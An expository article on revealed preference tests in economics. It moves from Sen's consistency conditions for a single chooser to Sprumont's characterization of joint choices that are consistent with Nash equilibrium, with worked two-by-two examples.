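# Testing game theory from observed choices: the revealed preference approach from individual and collective choice to strategic play

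## What is observed, what is hidden and what is tested

Revealed preference analysis is a method in economics for testing theories of choice when people's preferences can't be observed. The analyst knows which options were available and which ones people chose, and checks whether there are preferences under which the theory predicts those choices. Economists first applied the method to individual consumers. Since about 2000 they have also applied it to game theory, which studies people whose choices affect one another.

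Two people play a game shown as a table with two rows and two columns. Player 1 picks the row, U (up) or D (down), and player 2 picks the column, L (left) or R (right). Each cell is a joint action, a list with one action for each player, such as (U, L). An observer sees them choose (U, L) but does not know how much either player likes any of the four cells. Are they playing a Nash equilibrium, a joint action from which no player gains by changing only their own action?

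The observer knows only the game form, which consists of the players, their available actions and the outcomes these actions lead to. A game form becomes a game once each player has a preference ordering, which here means a complete and transitive ranking of the four joint actions. Complete means that the player can compare any two joint actions, perhaps as a tie. Transitive means that a player who ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, also ranks a at least as high as c. Equilibrium is a property of games, so the observer's question has no answer until preferences are specified.

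### Why the available actions must vary

A single observation of (U, L) cannot count against equilibrium play, because quite different games make (U, L) an equilibrium. Both players may like (U, L) best, in which case neither wants to move. Or their interests may be directly opposed. For example, player 1 might get 0 at (U, L), 1 at (U, R), −1 at (D, L) and 0 at (D, R), while player 2 gets the negative of each number. Then U is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and L is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so (U, L) is the only equilibrium. An analyst could build a similar pair of games around any other cell.

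*Game Theory via Revealed Preferences* (Ray and Zhou, 2000) starts from the difficulty of testing game theory when players' preferences are not observed. If a prediction fails, either the players did not follow the theory or the modeller assumed the wrong preferences, and a correct prediction leaves the same doubt. Paying laboratory subjects does not fully remove this doubt, because money is only a stand-in for what they care about, so the experiment tests the theory and the assumed preferences together.

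The observer can test equilibrium play by changing which actions are available and assuming that the players' preferences stay the same. Suppose the players first choose (U, L) from the whole table. The observer then removes R, so player 2 must play L, and player 1 chooses D over U. If (U, L) was an equilibrium, player 1 ranks it at least as high as (D, L), since otherwise player 1 would have switched to D. The second choice implies that player 1 ranks (D, L) at least as high as (U, L). Both can hold only if player 1 is indifferent between the two outcomes. Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2013) used a similar pair of observations in *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* to show that the hypothesis of equilibrium play can be rejected even when payoffs are unknown. The argument assumes that player 1 ranks (U, L) and (D, L) the same way whether or not R is available. Someone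 who regards L as a kindness only when player 2 could have chosen R would violate this assumption without being confused.

A choice function records what is chosen from each set of available options. When several options may be chosen from one set, economists also call it a choice correspondence. A joint choice function records which joint actions are chosen as each player's set of available actions varies. In the textbook chapter *Game Theory*, Chambers and Echenique (2016) call such a restricted set of actions a "budget" because it limits a player much as prices and income limit a shopper. Four of the nine game forms in the two-by-two table are single cells, where nobody has a choice. The other five appear below with one possible record of play. In *The Testable Implications of Zero-Sum Games*, Lee (2009) credits this example to the economist Yves Sprumont.

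| Open to player 1 | Open to player 2 | Joint actions chosen |
|---|---|---|
| U, D | L, R | (U, L) and (D, R) |
| U, D | L | (U, L) |
| U, D | R | (D, R) |
| U | L, R | (U, L) |
| D | L, R | (D, R) |

The last four rows are one-player menus, game forms in which at most one player has more than one action, so only that player's preferences can determine the outcome. Player 1 ranks (U, L) above (D, L), and (D, R) above (U, R). Player 2 ranks (U, L) above (U, R), and (D, R) above (D, L). Given these preferences, the full game has exactly two equilibria, (U, L) and (D, R), which are the outcomes recorded in the first row. The record is what equilibrium play would produce in a coordination game, where the players do well by matching.

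Neither player can move alone from (U, L) to (D, R), so none of the five choices shows how either player ranks those two outcomes. As Ray and Zhou observed, choices never reveal a player's preference between two outcomes when that player cannot switch from one to the other alone. This limits what an observer can conclude about efficiency. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change can make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The observed choices are consistent with two cases. If both players prefer (U, L) to (D, R), then (D, R) is an equilibrium but not a Pareto optimum. If player 1 prefers (U, L) and player 2 prefers (D, R), both outcomes are Pareto optimal.

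### Full and partial rationalization

Choices are rationalizable by a theory if they are consistent with it for at least one assignment of preferences to the players. (Game theorists also use the word for strategies that survive repeated elimination of bad ones, which is a separate idea.) Under full rationalization, the observed choices must be exactly the theory's predictions. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, required the selected joint actions to coincide with the Nash equilibria of each game, or with its Pareto optima when the theory under test is efficient group choice. He also studied partial rationalization, which only requires the observed choices to be among the predictions.

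The two standards can give different results on the same data. If we change the first row of the record so that the players only ever pick (U, L) from the whole table, and leave the one-player menus as they are, partial rationalization still holds because (U, L) is an equilibrium of the coordination game. Full rationalization fails because the choices from the one-player menus make (D, R) an equilibrium too, and the players never pick it from the whole table.

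Any data can be partially rationalized if payoffs may be tied. When each player gets the same payoff in all four cells, nobody gains from switching, so every joint action in every game form is an equilibrium. Even the contradictory pair of choices, in which player 1 picked U and then D against L, passes the test. To rule this out, Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017), in *General revealed preference theory*, require strict preferences, with no ties between joint actions. Barman and colleagues instead require each observed choice to be a strict equilibrium, one from which any switch makes the switching player worse off. For finite data the two requirements are equivalent, because an analyst who has found payoffs that make the observed choices strict equilibria can break the remaining ties in any way without reversing a strict comparison.

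Full rationalization also prevents total indifference from explaining every record. Total indifference then predicts that the players choose all four cells from the whole table, and the record above contradicts this. Ties remain possible, but they must appear in the data as several options chosen from one menu.

Both remedies have drawbacks. A strict-preference test rejects a player who is indifferent between U and D and picks one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Full rationalization requires the observer to have seen everything the players would have been willing to choose. Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, makes that assumption explicit, but it is a strong one if each game form was played only once. For data with a single outcome per game form, Ray and Snyder (2003), in *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games*, require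 only partial rationalization when they test for Nash equilibrium, because the game may have other equilibria that one observation leaves out. That seems the right default for most field data, since a full test would often reject the players' behavior only because the observer saw too few plays.

Neither definition provides a way to carry out the test. Both ask whether suitable preferences exist, and Chambers and colleagues point out that such a claim is hard to refute, like "there is a black swan", because however many candidate utility functions an analyst rejects, infinitely many remain. A finite set of joint actions has finitely many rankings, but checking them all can still be laborious. Two players have 576 pairs of strict orderings over the four cells of a two-by-two table, and about 132 billion over the nine cells of a three-by-three table. The analyst needs a condition that is stated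 only in terms of the observed choices and holds exactly when suitable preferences exist.

### From single choosers to players

The search for such conditions began with Samuelson in 1938. He complained that economists had officially given up utility as a measurable quantity, yet their work on consumers still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to start from purchases alone. In 1950 Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's requirement to cover chains of comparisons of any length. In 1959 Arrow dropped prices and incomes and studied choices from arbitrary finite menus. Schenone (2023) credits Arrow and a 1971 paper by Sen with the result that choices satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, a ban on certain reversals between menus, if and only if a complete and transitive ranking explains them. This result became the model for later work. Sen's paper also related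 the axiom to simpler conditions on how choices change as menus shrink and grow. Richter had already found, in 1966, a condition that works even when the observer has seen only some of the menus.

In 2000, Sprumont extended the question to joint choices and gave two conditions, one for shrinking and one for growing action sets, that together are necessary and sufficient for full Nash rationalization. Yanovskaya had preceded him with a 1980 paper, which Galambos cites alongside his. Ray and Zhou, working independently and publishing in 2001, studied games in which the players move in turn. The theory under test was subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which play is a Nash equilibrium in every part of a sequential game, including parts that the players never reach. In *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, Crescenzi (2025) uses close relatives of Sprumont's conditions for a different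 purpose. He assumes that everyone can see the players' preferences and asks which rules for solving games are reasonable. He shows that these conditions, together with two mild requirements about dominant and dominated strategies, single out Nash equilibrium. He traces both conditions through Sen to Chernoff's 1954 work on individual decisions.

In games, as in the older theory, preferences are unobserved, the evidence comes from varying the menus, and the aim is a set of necessary and sufficient conditions on the choices. But a single ranking no longer has to explain every choice. For settings with several agents, Bossert and Suzumura (2007) ask whether a whole profile of preference relations generates the behaviour under some theory of collective choice. Suppose an observer sees only the four one-player menus of the two-by-two table, and the choices are (U, L) over (D, L), (D, L) over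 (D, R), (D, R) over (U, R), and (U, R) over (U, L). If one person made these choices, they would form a cycle that no transitive ranking could explain. With two players there is no cycle, because the first and third choices belong to player 1 and the second and fourth to player 2. Player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to avoid a match. But the whole table then has no equilibrium in definite actions, so any single cell the pair chose from it would refute the theory.

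Joint choices also reveal less than individual ones. A shopper who takes an apple from a bowl of five fruits has ranked it against the other four. In a game, a chosen joint action reveals a player's preference only over the cells that this player could have reached by changing their own action alone. Galambos defines joint action s as directly revealed preferred to s′ by a player if the players chose s from some observed game form that also contains s′, and the two differ at most in that player's own action. A choice from a table with ten rows and ten columns thus gives nine comparisons for each player, whereas a single chooser would have revealed 99. Unchosen cells are even harder to interpret, because under full rationalization at least one player must have wanted to leave each of them, but the data do not always show which player.

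An analyst must first establish which game forms were observed and whether the recorded choices are all that the players would have made or only a sample. The full standard applies in the first case and the partial standard in the second. The analyst then derives each player's revealed rankings separately, using only comparisons in which that player alone changes action, and checks them against the conditions that the theory imposes. Because a pass means little if almost any behaviour would have passed, the analyst must also judge how demanding the test is. In the two-by-two table, there are 64 possible records if the players choose one joint action from each of the five game forms. Sixteen of these are partially rationalizable as Nash equilibria in strict preferences and twelve are fully rationalizable, so players who picked at random, with every record equally likely, would pass the partial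 test one time in four.

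## Testing one person's choices for a consistent preference

A test of equilibrium play includes a test of whether each player chooses consistently from one-player menus. The theory for one person is that they have a preference ordering of the options and choose whatever ranks highest on each menu. Let C(A) be the set of one or more options that the person chooses from menu A. The standard is full rationalization, which requires C(A) to be exactly the set of top-ranked options in A.

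### Alpha, beta and gamma

The economist Amartya Sen labelled the conditions in his 1971 paper with Greek letters.

Alpha requires that a person who chooses an option from a menu also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, if B ⊆ A, then C(A) ∩ B ⊆ C(B). A diner in Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, violates alpha. The diner chooses apple pie (a) over brownies (b), but switches to brownies on hearing that chocolate mousse (c) is also available. Here C({a, b}) = {a} and C({a, b, c}) = {b}. No ordering fits these choices, because choosing b from all three desserts means that b ranks at least as high as a, so b should also be among the choices from {a, b}.

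Beta requires that if a person chooses two options from one menu, they choose both or neither from any larger menu that contains it. In symbols, if A ⊆ B, x and y are both in C(A), and y is in C(B), then x is in C(B). *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) gives the example of a traveller who picks Amsterdam over Brussels but would accept either place when choosing between Brussels and Korea, or between Amsterdam and Korea. From all three, the traveller would accept Amsterdam or Korea but not Brussels. This violates beta because Brussels and Korea tie when they are the only options.

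Gamma requires that if a person chooses the same option from each of two menus, they also choose it from the union of those menus: C(A) ∩ C(B) ⊆ C(A ∪ B). Border (2012), *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, gives an example that violates gamma. The person would accept either option from any pair, but only a or b from {a, b, c}. Option c is therefore acceptable in {a, c} and in {b, c}, but not in their union.

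Alpha and gamma together are weaker than alpha and beta. In *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions*, Brandt and Dong (2022) set out the classic results that alpha and gamma hold exactly when some complete ranking without cycles of strict preference explains the choices, and that alpha and beta hold exactly when a transitive ranking does. Schenone's traveller satisfies alpha and gamma, and never picks a place when he prefers another available one. But he violates beta because his preferences aren't transitive: he prefers Amsterdam to Brussels, yet is indifferent between either city and Korea. Such indifference can come from the limits of perception. Border notes that he may be indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms of sugar in his coffee for every n, and still care about the difference between one microgram and ten million. A failure of beta alone is therefore weaker evidence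 of muddled choice than a failure of alpha.

An analyst can check beta only if the record shows ties, and most records do not. Border imagines eating a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday from the same cafeteria. Those lunches could be three picks from a set of tied options, or a single plan for the week. An experimenter can ask people to cross out the options they reject and treat the rest as chosen, but a shop's sales records contain no such information. If the record shows exactly one choice from each menu, beta holds automatically and only alpha is left to test.

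### Building the ordering from pairs

Suppose that the analyst has seen a choice from every menu and that alpha and beta hold. The revealed base relation ranks x at least as high as y if x is in C({x, y}). Four steps show that this relation is an ordering and explains every observed choice.

1. The relation is complete, because the person chooses at least one option from every pair.
2. It is also transitive. Suppose x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. The person must choose something from {x, y, z}. If z is among the choices, alpha puts z in C({y, z}) alongside y, and beta then adds y to the choices from all three. If y is among them, the same argument with the pair {x, y} adds x. So x is in C({x, y, z}) in every case, and by alpha it is in C({x, z}).
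3. Every chosen option is at the top of its menu. If x is in C(A), alpha puts x in C({x, y}) for every other y in A.
4. Every option at the top of a menu is chosen. Suppose x ranks at least as high as everything in A, and take any other z in C(A). By alpha, z is in C({x, z}). So is x, and beta therefore puts x in C(A).

Conversely, anyone who follows an ordering satisfies both properties, because a top option stays on top when others leave the menu, and options that tie in one menu tie in every menu. They also satisfy gamma, since an option that ranks at least as high as everything in A and everything in B ranks at least as high as everything in A ∪ B.

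The argument builds the ordering from pairs and triples alone, and Border points out that the classic theorem needs no other menus. Ten options form 45 pairs and 120 triples, out of 1,013 menus of two or more options. The analyst can still use choices from larger menus to check the ordering further.

The weak axiom of revealed preference combines alpha and beta in one condition. If a person chooses x from a menu that contains y, they never choose y while rejecting x from another menu that contains both. In symbols, if x and y are both in A ∩ B, x is in C(A) and y is in C(B), then x is in C(B). Alpha and beta are the special cases in which one menu contains the other. Together they imply the weak axiom whenever the data include a choice from the menu {x, y}, because alpha puts both options in C({x, y}) and beta then puts x in C(B).

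A violation of the weak axiom does not show what kind of inconsistency caused it, so Schenone splits the axiom into two conditions that an analyst can check separately. The first holds exactly when the choices from pairs form an ordering, and the second exactly when the choices from pairs predict those from larger menus. His traveller fails only the first condition, while a shopper in another example fails only the second. When choosing from pairs, the shopper ranks apples first, bananas and kiwis equal second, and dates last, but would take either apples or dates when offered all four fruits.

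With three options and one choice from each menu, all the possible records fit in a small table. Each of the three pairs allows two choices and the full menu allows three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 records. Only six of these come from an ordering, one for each way of ranking the three options without ties.

| Menu | A record that passes | A record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | a |
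| {b, c} | b | b |
| {a, c} | a | a |
| {a, b, c} | a | b |

The record that passes comes from the ordering a, b, c. The other record has the same choices from pairs but breaks alpha, because the person picks b from all three options but picks a over b when c is removed. All eighteen failures break alpha. In twelve of them, the choices from pairs form an ordering, but the person doesn't pick its top option from the full menu. In the other six, the choices from pairs form a cycle, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, so any option the person picks from the full menu is rejected in one of the pairs.

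If every record is equally likely, someone choosing at random among three options would pass one time in four. Adding options makes it harder to pass by luck. With four options there are 20,736 single-valued records and 24 orderings, so random choice passes one time in 864. Recording ties also makes it harder. Three options then allow 189 records, of which 13, about 7 percent, come from an ordering.

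### When some menus are missing

Field data rarely include every pair and triple, and alpha and beta are much less useful without them. If someone picks a from {a, b, c} and b from {a, b, d}, neither menu contains the other, so neither property applies. The choices still violate the weak axiom because a and b were available both times.

But choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still form a cycle. Suppose the only data are choices from three pairs: a over b, b over c, and c over a. No two options appear together in more than one menu, so no choice directly contradicts another and the weak axiom holds, yet no transitive ordering fits. If the analyst had also seen a choice from {a, b, c}, the data would have violated the weak axiom whichever option the person chose. Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, prove that the weak axiom always guarantees some kind of ranking that explains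 the choices, but guarantees a transitive one only when the data include suitable menus, such as all the pairs and triples.

Richter's congruence axiom closes this gap by covering chains of comparisons as well as direct ones. A person directly reveals a preference for x over y by choosing x from a menu that contains y, and the preference is strict if they do not also choose y. The preference is indirect if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x to y, for example when the person chooses x when u is available and u when y is available. Write x W y if x is directly or indirectly revealed preferred to y. Congruence states that if x W y and the person chooses y from a menu B that contains x, then they also choose x from B. In symbols, if x W y, x is in B and y is in C(B), then x is in C(B).

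Congruence holds if and only if some complete and transitive ordering explains the choices, whatever menus the data contain. The chains alone give a transitive ranking that may leave some options uncompared. Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem allows us to fill those gaps without reversing any strict comparison. When the data record a single choice from each menu, congruence is equivalent to the strong axiom, Houthakker's condition on chains. Demuynck and Lauwers (2005) later extended congruence to games in *Nash rationalizability of collective choice over lotteries*.

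To carry out the test, the analyst draws a graph with one point for each option. For every observed menu, an arrow runs from each chosen option to every other option in that menu, and the arrow is strict if the person did not choose the option it points to. The analyst then takes the transitive closure by adding an arrow from x to y wherever a path of arrows leads from x to y. The data fail the test if a strict arrow runs from x to y and any arrow, original or added, runs from y to x. A cycle without strict arrows does not fail the test, because the person could rank all the options in it equally.

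| Observed menu | Chosen | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a and b | a → b, b → a |
| {b, c, d} | b | b → c (strict), b → d (strict) |
| {a, c} | c | c → a (strict) |

This record passes the weak axiom because no two options appear together in more than one menu. It fails congruence because a path leads from a through b to c, and a strict arrow leads from c back to a. If the person had picked a from {a, c}, that arrow would have pointed the other way and the record would have passed. The ordering would then rank a and b equally, above c and d. The data don't show how the person ranks c against d, so the analyst may complete the ordering either way.

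Chambers and colleagues note that an algorithm can check for forbidden cycles using only the observed comparisons, and that one such cycle proves that no ordering of the options fits the person's choices. This proof applies to the options as the analyst has described them.

The check takes little computing time. The textbook method for the transitive closure takes on the order of n³ steps for n options, or about a million steps for a hundred options. A faster method sorts the options into groups whose members can all reach one another along the arrows, then looks for a strict arrow between two members of the same group, which exists exactly when there is a forbidden cycle. For purchase data, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma (2012) gave an algorithm that takes on the order of n² steps, where n is now the number of observations, and proved that no algorithm can do better than order n log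 n. Their test is for the generalized axiom, the ban on cycles in Afriat's theorem about consumers, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

### When the menu changes what an option means

All of these conditions treat an option as the same thing in every menu. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) came to reject judging choices by such conditions, including his own alpha. He called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused" because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

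One of his examples is a dinner guest who sees a single apple left in the basket and politely takes nothing. The guest would have taken an apple if there had been two. These choices violate alpha in the same way as the diner's switch from apple pie to brownies, but the guest is not confused. In another example, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but stays home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The person invited learns something about the host from the longer menu. The dinner guest learns nothing from the second apple, which only makes it polite to take one.

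A common reply is to describe the options more fully. Brandt and Harrenstein suggest that a modest person who won't take the largest slice of cake is choosing between combinations of a slice and what it leaves for everyone else. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) treat the tea example similarly, distinguishing tea in a house presumed free of cocaine from tea in a house where people use it. A guest who prefers the first to staying home, and staying home to the second, has transitive preferences. The explanation also needs an assumption about risk, because a guest who is offered only tea doesn't know whether people in the house use cocaine.

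In the apple example, Bossert and Suzumura keep the original options and add the norm to the model. The analyst lists which options the norm forbids in each menu and compares the chosen option only with the permitted ones. A guest who takes nothing when one apple is left then doesn't reveal a dislike of apples, but a guest who takes one of two apples does reveal a preference for an apple over nothing. Bossert and Suzumura adapt Richter's condition to these narrower comparisons, so the guest's choices can still be tested for consistency once the analyst has specified the norm.

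Both replies make the test easier to pass, and without limits on them, any record of choices would pass. If the analyst describes every option together with the menu it came from, no option appears in two menus, so no two choices can conflict. Bossert and Suzumura require only that a norm permit at least one option in each menu, so a norm that forbids everything except what the person chose would also explain any record.

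Some defenders of alpha and beta respond that these properties were only meant for changes of menu that do not alter what the chooser knows about the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, it is unclear how far anyone can pick out those cases without using criteria of the same type as alpha. The best safeguard is to fix the description of the options, and any norms, before looking at the choices. An experimenter can also draw the menus by lottery in front of the subjects, so that they learn nothing about the options from seeing a longer menu. That would solve the problem in the tea example but not in the last-apple example, because a polite guest would leave the last apple however it came to be the last one.

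## Testing simultaneous choices for Nash equilibrium

Alpha and beta test what a player does when nobody else has a choice. Equilibrium play also restricts what happens when several players choose at once. Players whose separate choices are consistent may still end up at a joint action where one of them would prefer to switch actions. Sprumont's theorem covers both conditions for players who move simultaneously.

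### The data

Each player i has a finite set Aᵢ of conceivable actions. The observer limits player i to a non-empty subset Bᵢ of Aᵢ, and the resulting game form is the product B = B₁ × … × Bₙ, which contains every combination of the available actions. The observer can remove only whole actions, so no game form is a two-by-two table with only the cell (D, R) missing. For each game form B, the joint choice function f gives the non-empty set f(B) of joint actions that the players choose.

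Sprumont assumes a complete domain, meaning that the data include a choice from every product of action sets. A set of k actions has 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets, so a three-by-three table has 7 × 7 = 49 game forms. Nine of these are single cells, 24 give exactly one player a choice, and 16 give both players a choice. A laboratory could run all 49, but a ten-by-ten table has 1,046,529.

A joint choice function f is Nash-rationalizable if one ranking per player makes f(B) exactly the set of Nash equilibria for every B.

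### How choices persist when game forms shrink and grow

Persistence under contraction has two parts, which Lee labels PC1 and PC2. PC1 applies alpha to joint actions. It requires that if the players choose a joint action from some game form, they also choose it from any smaller game form that contains it. Equilibrium play satisfies PC1 because removing actions never gives a player a new reason to deviate.

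PC2 applies only when B is a one-player menu. It requires that if a smaller menu B′ contains something the player chooses from B, then the player also chooses from B everything they choose from B′. Given PC1, this is the same as beta.

PC2 would be wrong for larger game forms. Suppose two players choose both (U, L) and (D, R) from the two-by-two table, as in the coordination game. Player 1 then gains a third action, M, which is better than D against R but worse than U against L. Now (U, L) is still an equilibrium and (D, R) is not. A single chooser who accepted two options from a short menu and only one of them from a longer menu would violate beta, but these players are playing equilibria in both games. Their earlier choices showed only that neither player wanted to deviate from either outcome on their own, not that they ranked the two outcomes equally.

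Persistence under expansion requires that if the players choose a joint action from both of the game forms B and B′, they also choose it from B ∨ B′, the game form in which each player has every action available to them in either one. When B and B′ are menus for the same player, with the others' actions held fixed, this condition is gamma.

| Condition | In symbols | One-person counterpart |
|---|---|---|
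| PC1 | If B′ ⊆ B, then f(B) ∩ B′ ⊆ f(B′) | alpha |
| PC2 | If B is a one-player menu, B′ ⊆ B and f(B) ∩ B′ ≠ ∅, then f(B′) ⊆ f(B) | beta |
| Persistence under expansion | f(B) ∩ f(B′) ⊆ f(B ∨ B′) | gamma |

Expansion is more demanding for games than gamma is for one person, because a merged game form can contain cells that were in neither of the original forms. For example, the column {U, D} × {L} and the row {U} × {L, R} together contain three cells, but merging them gives the whole table, which also includes (D, R). Expansion requires that if the players choose (U, L) from both the column and the row, they also choose it from the whole table, even if they both prefer (D, R). This is right for Nash equilibrium, since neither player can move from (U, L) to (D, R) alone.

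Players who can make agreements may violate expansion. An example from Crescenzi uses strong Nash equilibrium, a joint action from which no group of players can gain by changing their actions together. Both players get 2 at (U, L), 0 at (U, R), and 1 at each of (D, L) and (D, R). Neither player gains by moving alone from (D, R), so it is a strong Nash equilibrium when play is restricted to its row or to its column. It is not one in the whole table, because both players gain by moving together to (U, L).

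### Why these conditions are enough

Sprumont proved that a joint choice function is Nash-rationalizable if and only if it satisfies persistence under contraction and persistence under expansion. The "only if" direction has a short proof. Suppose f(B) is always the set of equilibria. PC1 holds because players have fewer actions to switch to in a smaller game form, and PC2 holds because the equilibria of a one-player menu are that player's top-ranked options. Persistence under expansion holds because, if a is an equilibrium of both B and B′, any action a player could switch to in B ∨ B′ was already available to that player in B or B′, where switching to it did not make the player better off.

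For the other direction, suppose that the data satisfy all the conditions. Three steps produce suitable preferences.

1. Build each player's ranking from one-player menus. Fix the other players' actions. On the remaining menus PC1 and PC2 are alpha and beta, so the choices from pairs give a complete and transitive ranking of player i's actions against those fixed actions. Do this for every combination of the others' actions. The result is a set of short rankings, which the analyst may stack in any order to form one ranking of all the joint actions. For player 1, for instance, everything in column L can go above everything in column R. The order of stacking does not matter, because equilibrium depends only on comparisons within a short ranking.
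2. Show that every chosen joint action is an equilibrium. Suppose the players choose a from B, and let b be any joint action in B that player i could reach from a by changing only their own action. The menu {a, b} is a smaller game form that contains a, so by PC1 player i chooses a from it. Player i therefore ranks a at least as high as b. This holds for every player and every such b, so nobody gains by leaving a.
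3. Show that the players choose every equilibrium. Suppose a is an equilibrium of B. For each player, take the menu of everything in B that this player could reach from a alone. Since a is at the top of that menu, the player chooses it. Now merge player 1's menu with player 2's. The merged form gives those two players all their actions in B and holds everyone else at a, and by expansion the players choose a from it. Merging in the other players' menus one at a time eventually gives B itself, so a is in f(B).

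Only the first step uses PC2, to make the rankings transitive. If the data satisfy PC1 and expansion but violate PC2, the players choose exactly the joint actions that no player wants to deviate from, but at least one player has intransitive preferences, like the traveller who accepted Brussels against Korea but not against Amsterdam. When the players choose only one joint action from each game form, PC2 follows from PC1.

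The proof also suggests a faster way to run the test. Checking expansion directly in a three-by-three table requires going through 1,176 pairs of game forms. Instead, the analyst can read the players' rankings from the 18 two-cell menus and check that the rankings are transitive. These rankings determine the equilibria of the 22 larger game forms, and the data pass if the players chose exactly those equilibria in each one. If the data fail at this second step, the analyst can identify a game form where the players chose a cell that one of them would leave or did not choose an equilibrium.

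### The 64 records of a two-by-two table

In the two-by-two table, four menus contain two cells each, and the only larger game form is the table itself. If the players choose one joint action each time, there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns of choice on the small menus and four possible choices from the whole table, so there are 64 possible records. On the small menus, a player can always take the same action, match the other player's action by aiming for (U, L) or (D, R), or mismatch it by aiming for (U, R) or (D, L). The table below shows the equilibria that each combination implies.

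| | Player 2 always L | Player 2 always R | Player 2 matches | Player 2 mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 always U | (U, L) | (U, R) | (U, L) | (U, R) |
| Player 1 always D | (D, L) | (D, R) | (D, R) | (D, L) |
| Player 1 matches | (U, L) | (D, R) | (U, L) and (D, R) | none |
| Player 1 mismatches | (D, L) | (U, R) | none | (U, R) and (D, L) |

In twelve of the sixteen patterns, at least one player always takes the same action, and the other player's reply to it determines a single equilibrium. The two patterns in which both players match or both mismatch have two equilibria each, and the remaining two have none.

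Each of the twelve patterns with one equilibrium gives one record that passes the full test. In that record, the players choose the equilibrium from the whole table. The patterns with two equilibria give none, because a record with one choice per game form must leave an equilibrium out. The full test therefore accepts 12 of the 64 records. The partial test also accepts the choice of either equilibrium in the two patterns that have two, which adds four records for a total of 16.

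Of the 52 records that fail the full test, 48 violate contraction, because at least one player rejects the chosen cell when only that player can move. The other four satisfy contraction but violate expansion. In those four, the players choose only one of two equilibria, like the pair in the coordination game who only picked (U, L).

If the observer records every acceptable joint action, each of the four small menus allows three answers and the whole table allows 15. Of the 81 × 15 = 1,215 possible records, 79 (about 6.5 percent) pass the full test. Passing by luck is almost impossible in larger tables. In a three-by-three table with one choice per game form, players who picked at random would pass the full test less than once in 450 trillion attempts.

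Larger tables also show a difference between the full and partial tests that does not appear in the two-by-two table. Suppose two friends each go to the station, the café or the museum, and both care only about meeting. When all three places are open they meet at the station, and when the museum closes they meet at the café. A single chooser who switched like this would violate alpha, and the friends' record violates PC1. Yet both meetings are equilibria, so the friends have only switched equilibria. For strict preferences and one choice per game form, the partial test requires contraction only where the smaller game form is a one-player menu, and the friends can pass it.

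### When no joint action is stable

The two patterns without an equilibrium have the structure of matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Whichever cell the players choose from the whole table, one of them would have preferred their other action, so contraction fails. All eight records with these patterns fail both the full and the partial test.

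Lee points out that testing choices from every game form assumes that every game form has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Players whose preferences leave some game form without one will fail the test however they play. A failure may therefore mean either that the players did not play an equilibrium or that they had no pure-strategy equilibrium to play, in which case game theory predicts that they will randomize.

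This problem gets worse as the table gets larger. A three-by-three table contains nine two-by-two game forms. If the players' strict rankings are random, each has a one-in-eight chance of having no equilibrium. On average, more than one will have no equilibrium, and a single one is enough to make the whole record fail.

Galambos requires a choice only from one-player menus and lets f(B) be empty elsewhere. The proof above still holds, because only its first step requires a nonempty choice, and that step uses only one-player menus. An observer could let the players revise their actions until nobody wants to change, and record an empty set if they never settle. In a one-shot experiment, however, the players must act, and the observer sees a cell even if each player chose by tossing a coin. Before treating a failure as evidence against equilibrium play, the analyst should check whether the choices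 from one-player menus already rule out an equilibrium in that game form.

### What the choices leave open

Data that pass the full test determine a player's ranking of only the pairs of joint actions that the player can switch between alone. In a two-by-two table, each player makes two such comparisons, and six of the 24 strict orderings of the four cells agree with both. So any data that pass with one choice per game form are consistent with 36 pairs of strict orderings, one for each player. In a three-by-three table, the number of pairs is 2,822,400.

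These preferences can describe very different situations. Suppose player 1 always chooses D, player 2 always chooses R, and they choose (D, R) from the whole table. In exactly one of the 36 pairs of orderings that fit these choices, both players prefer (U, L) to (D, R). The game is then a prisoner's dilemma: each player has a best action whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither took it. In nine other pairs, (D, R) is both players' favourite outcome. Because the players make the same choices in all five game forms in either case, an analyst can predict what they will do when an action is removed, but not whether they would sign a contract to play (U, L).

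More comparisons become possible when different joint actions lead to the same outcome. The model treats each joint action as a separate outcome, although Galambos notes that his results would extend to the more general case. Suppose (D, L) and (U, R) both mean that there is no deal, and player 1 always chooses U. Then player 1 prefers (U, L) to no deal and no deal to (D, R), so by transitivity player 1 prefers (U, L) to (D, R), even though no one-player menu contains both joint actions. The extra information also makes the test stricter, because the analyst can no longer combine the short rankings in any order.

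### Removing players instead of actions

According to Galambos, Yanovskaya's 1980 article, published in Russian, and Sprumont's work both characterize joint choices that are consistent with Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. He describes Yanovskaya's and Sprumont's conditions as very similar to the two consistency conditions that Peleg and Tijs (1996) used to axiomatize Nash equilibrium in *The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Forms*. Peleg and Tijs studied solution concepts, which are rules that select joint actions for each game given the players' preferences.

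Peleg and Tijs make a game smaller by removing players. Suppose (a, b, c) is a solution to a three-player game, and player 3 commits to c and leaves. Consistency requires (a, b) to be a solution to the two-player game that remains. Converse consistency requires a joint action to solve the original game if every smaller group's actions solve the game that remains when the other players commit to theirs and leave. One-person rationality, which requires a player who is alone to choose a best action, completes the characterization of Nash equilibrium.

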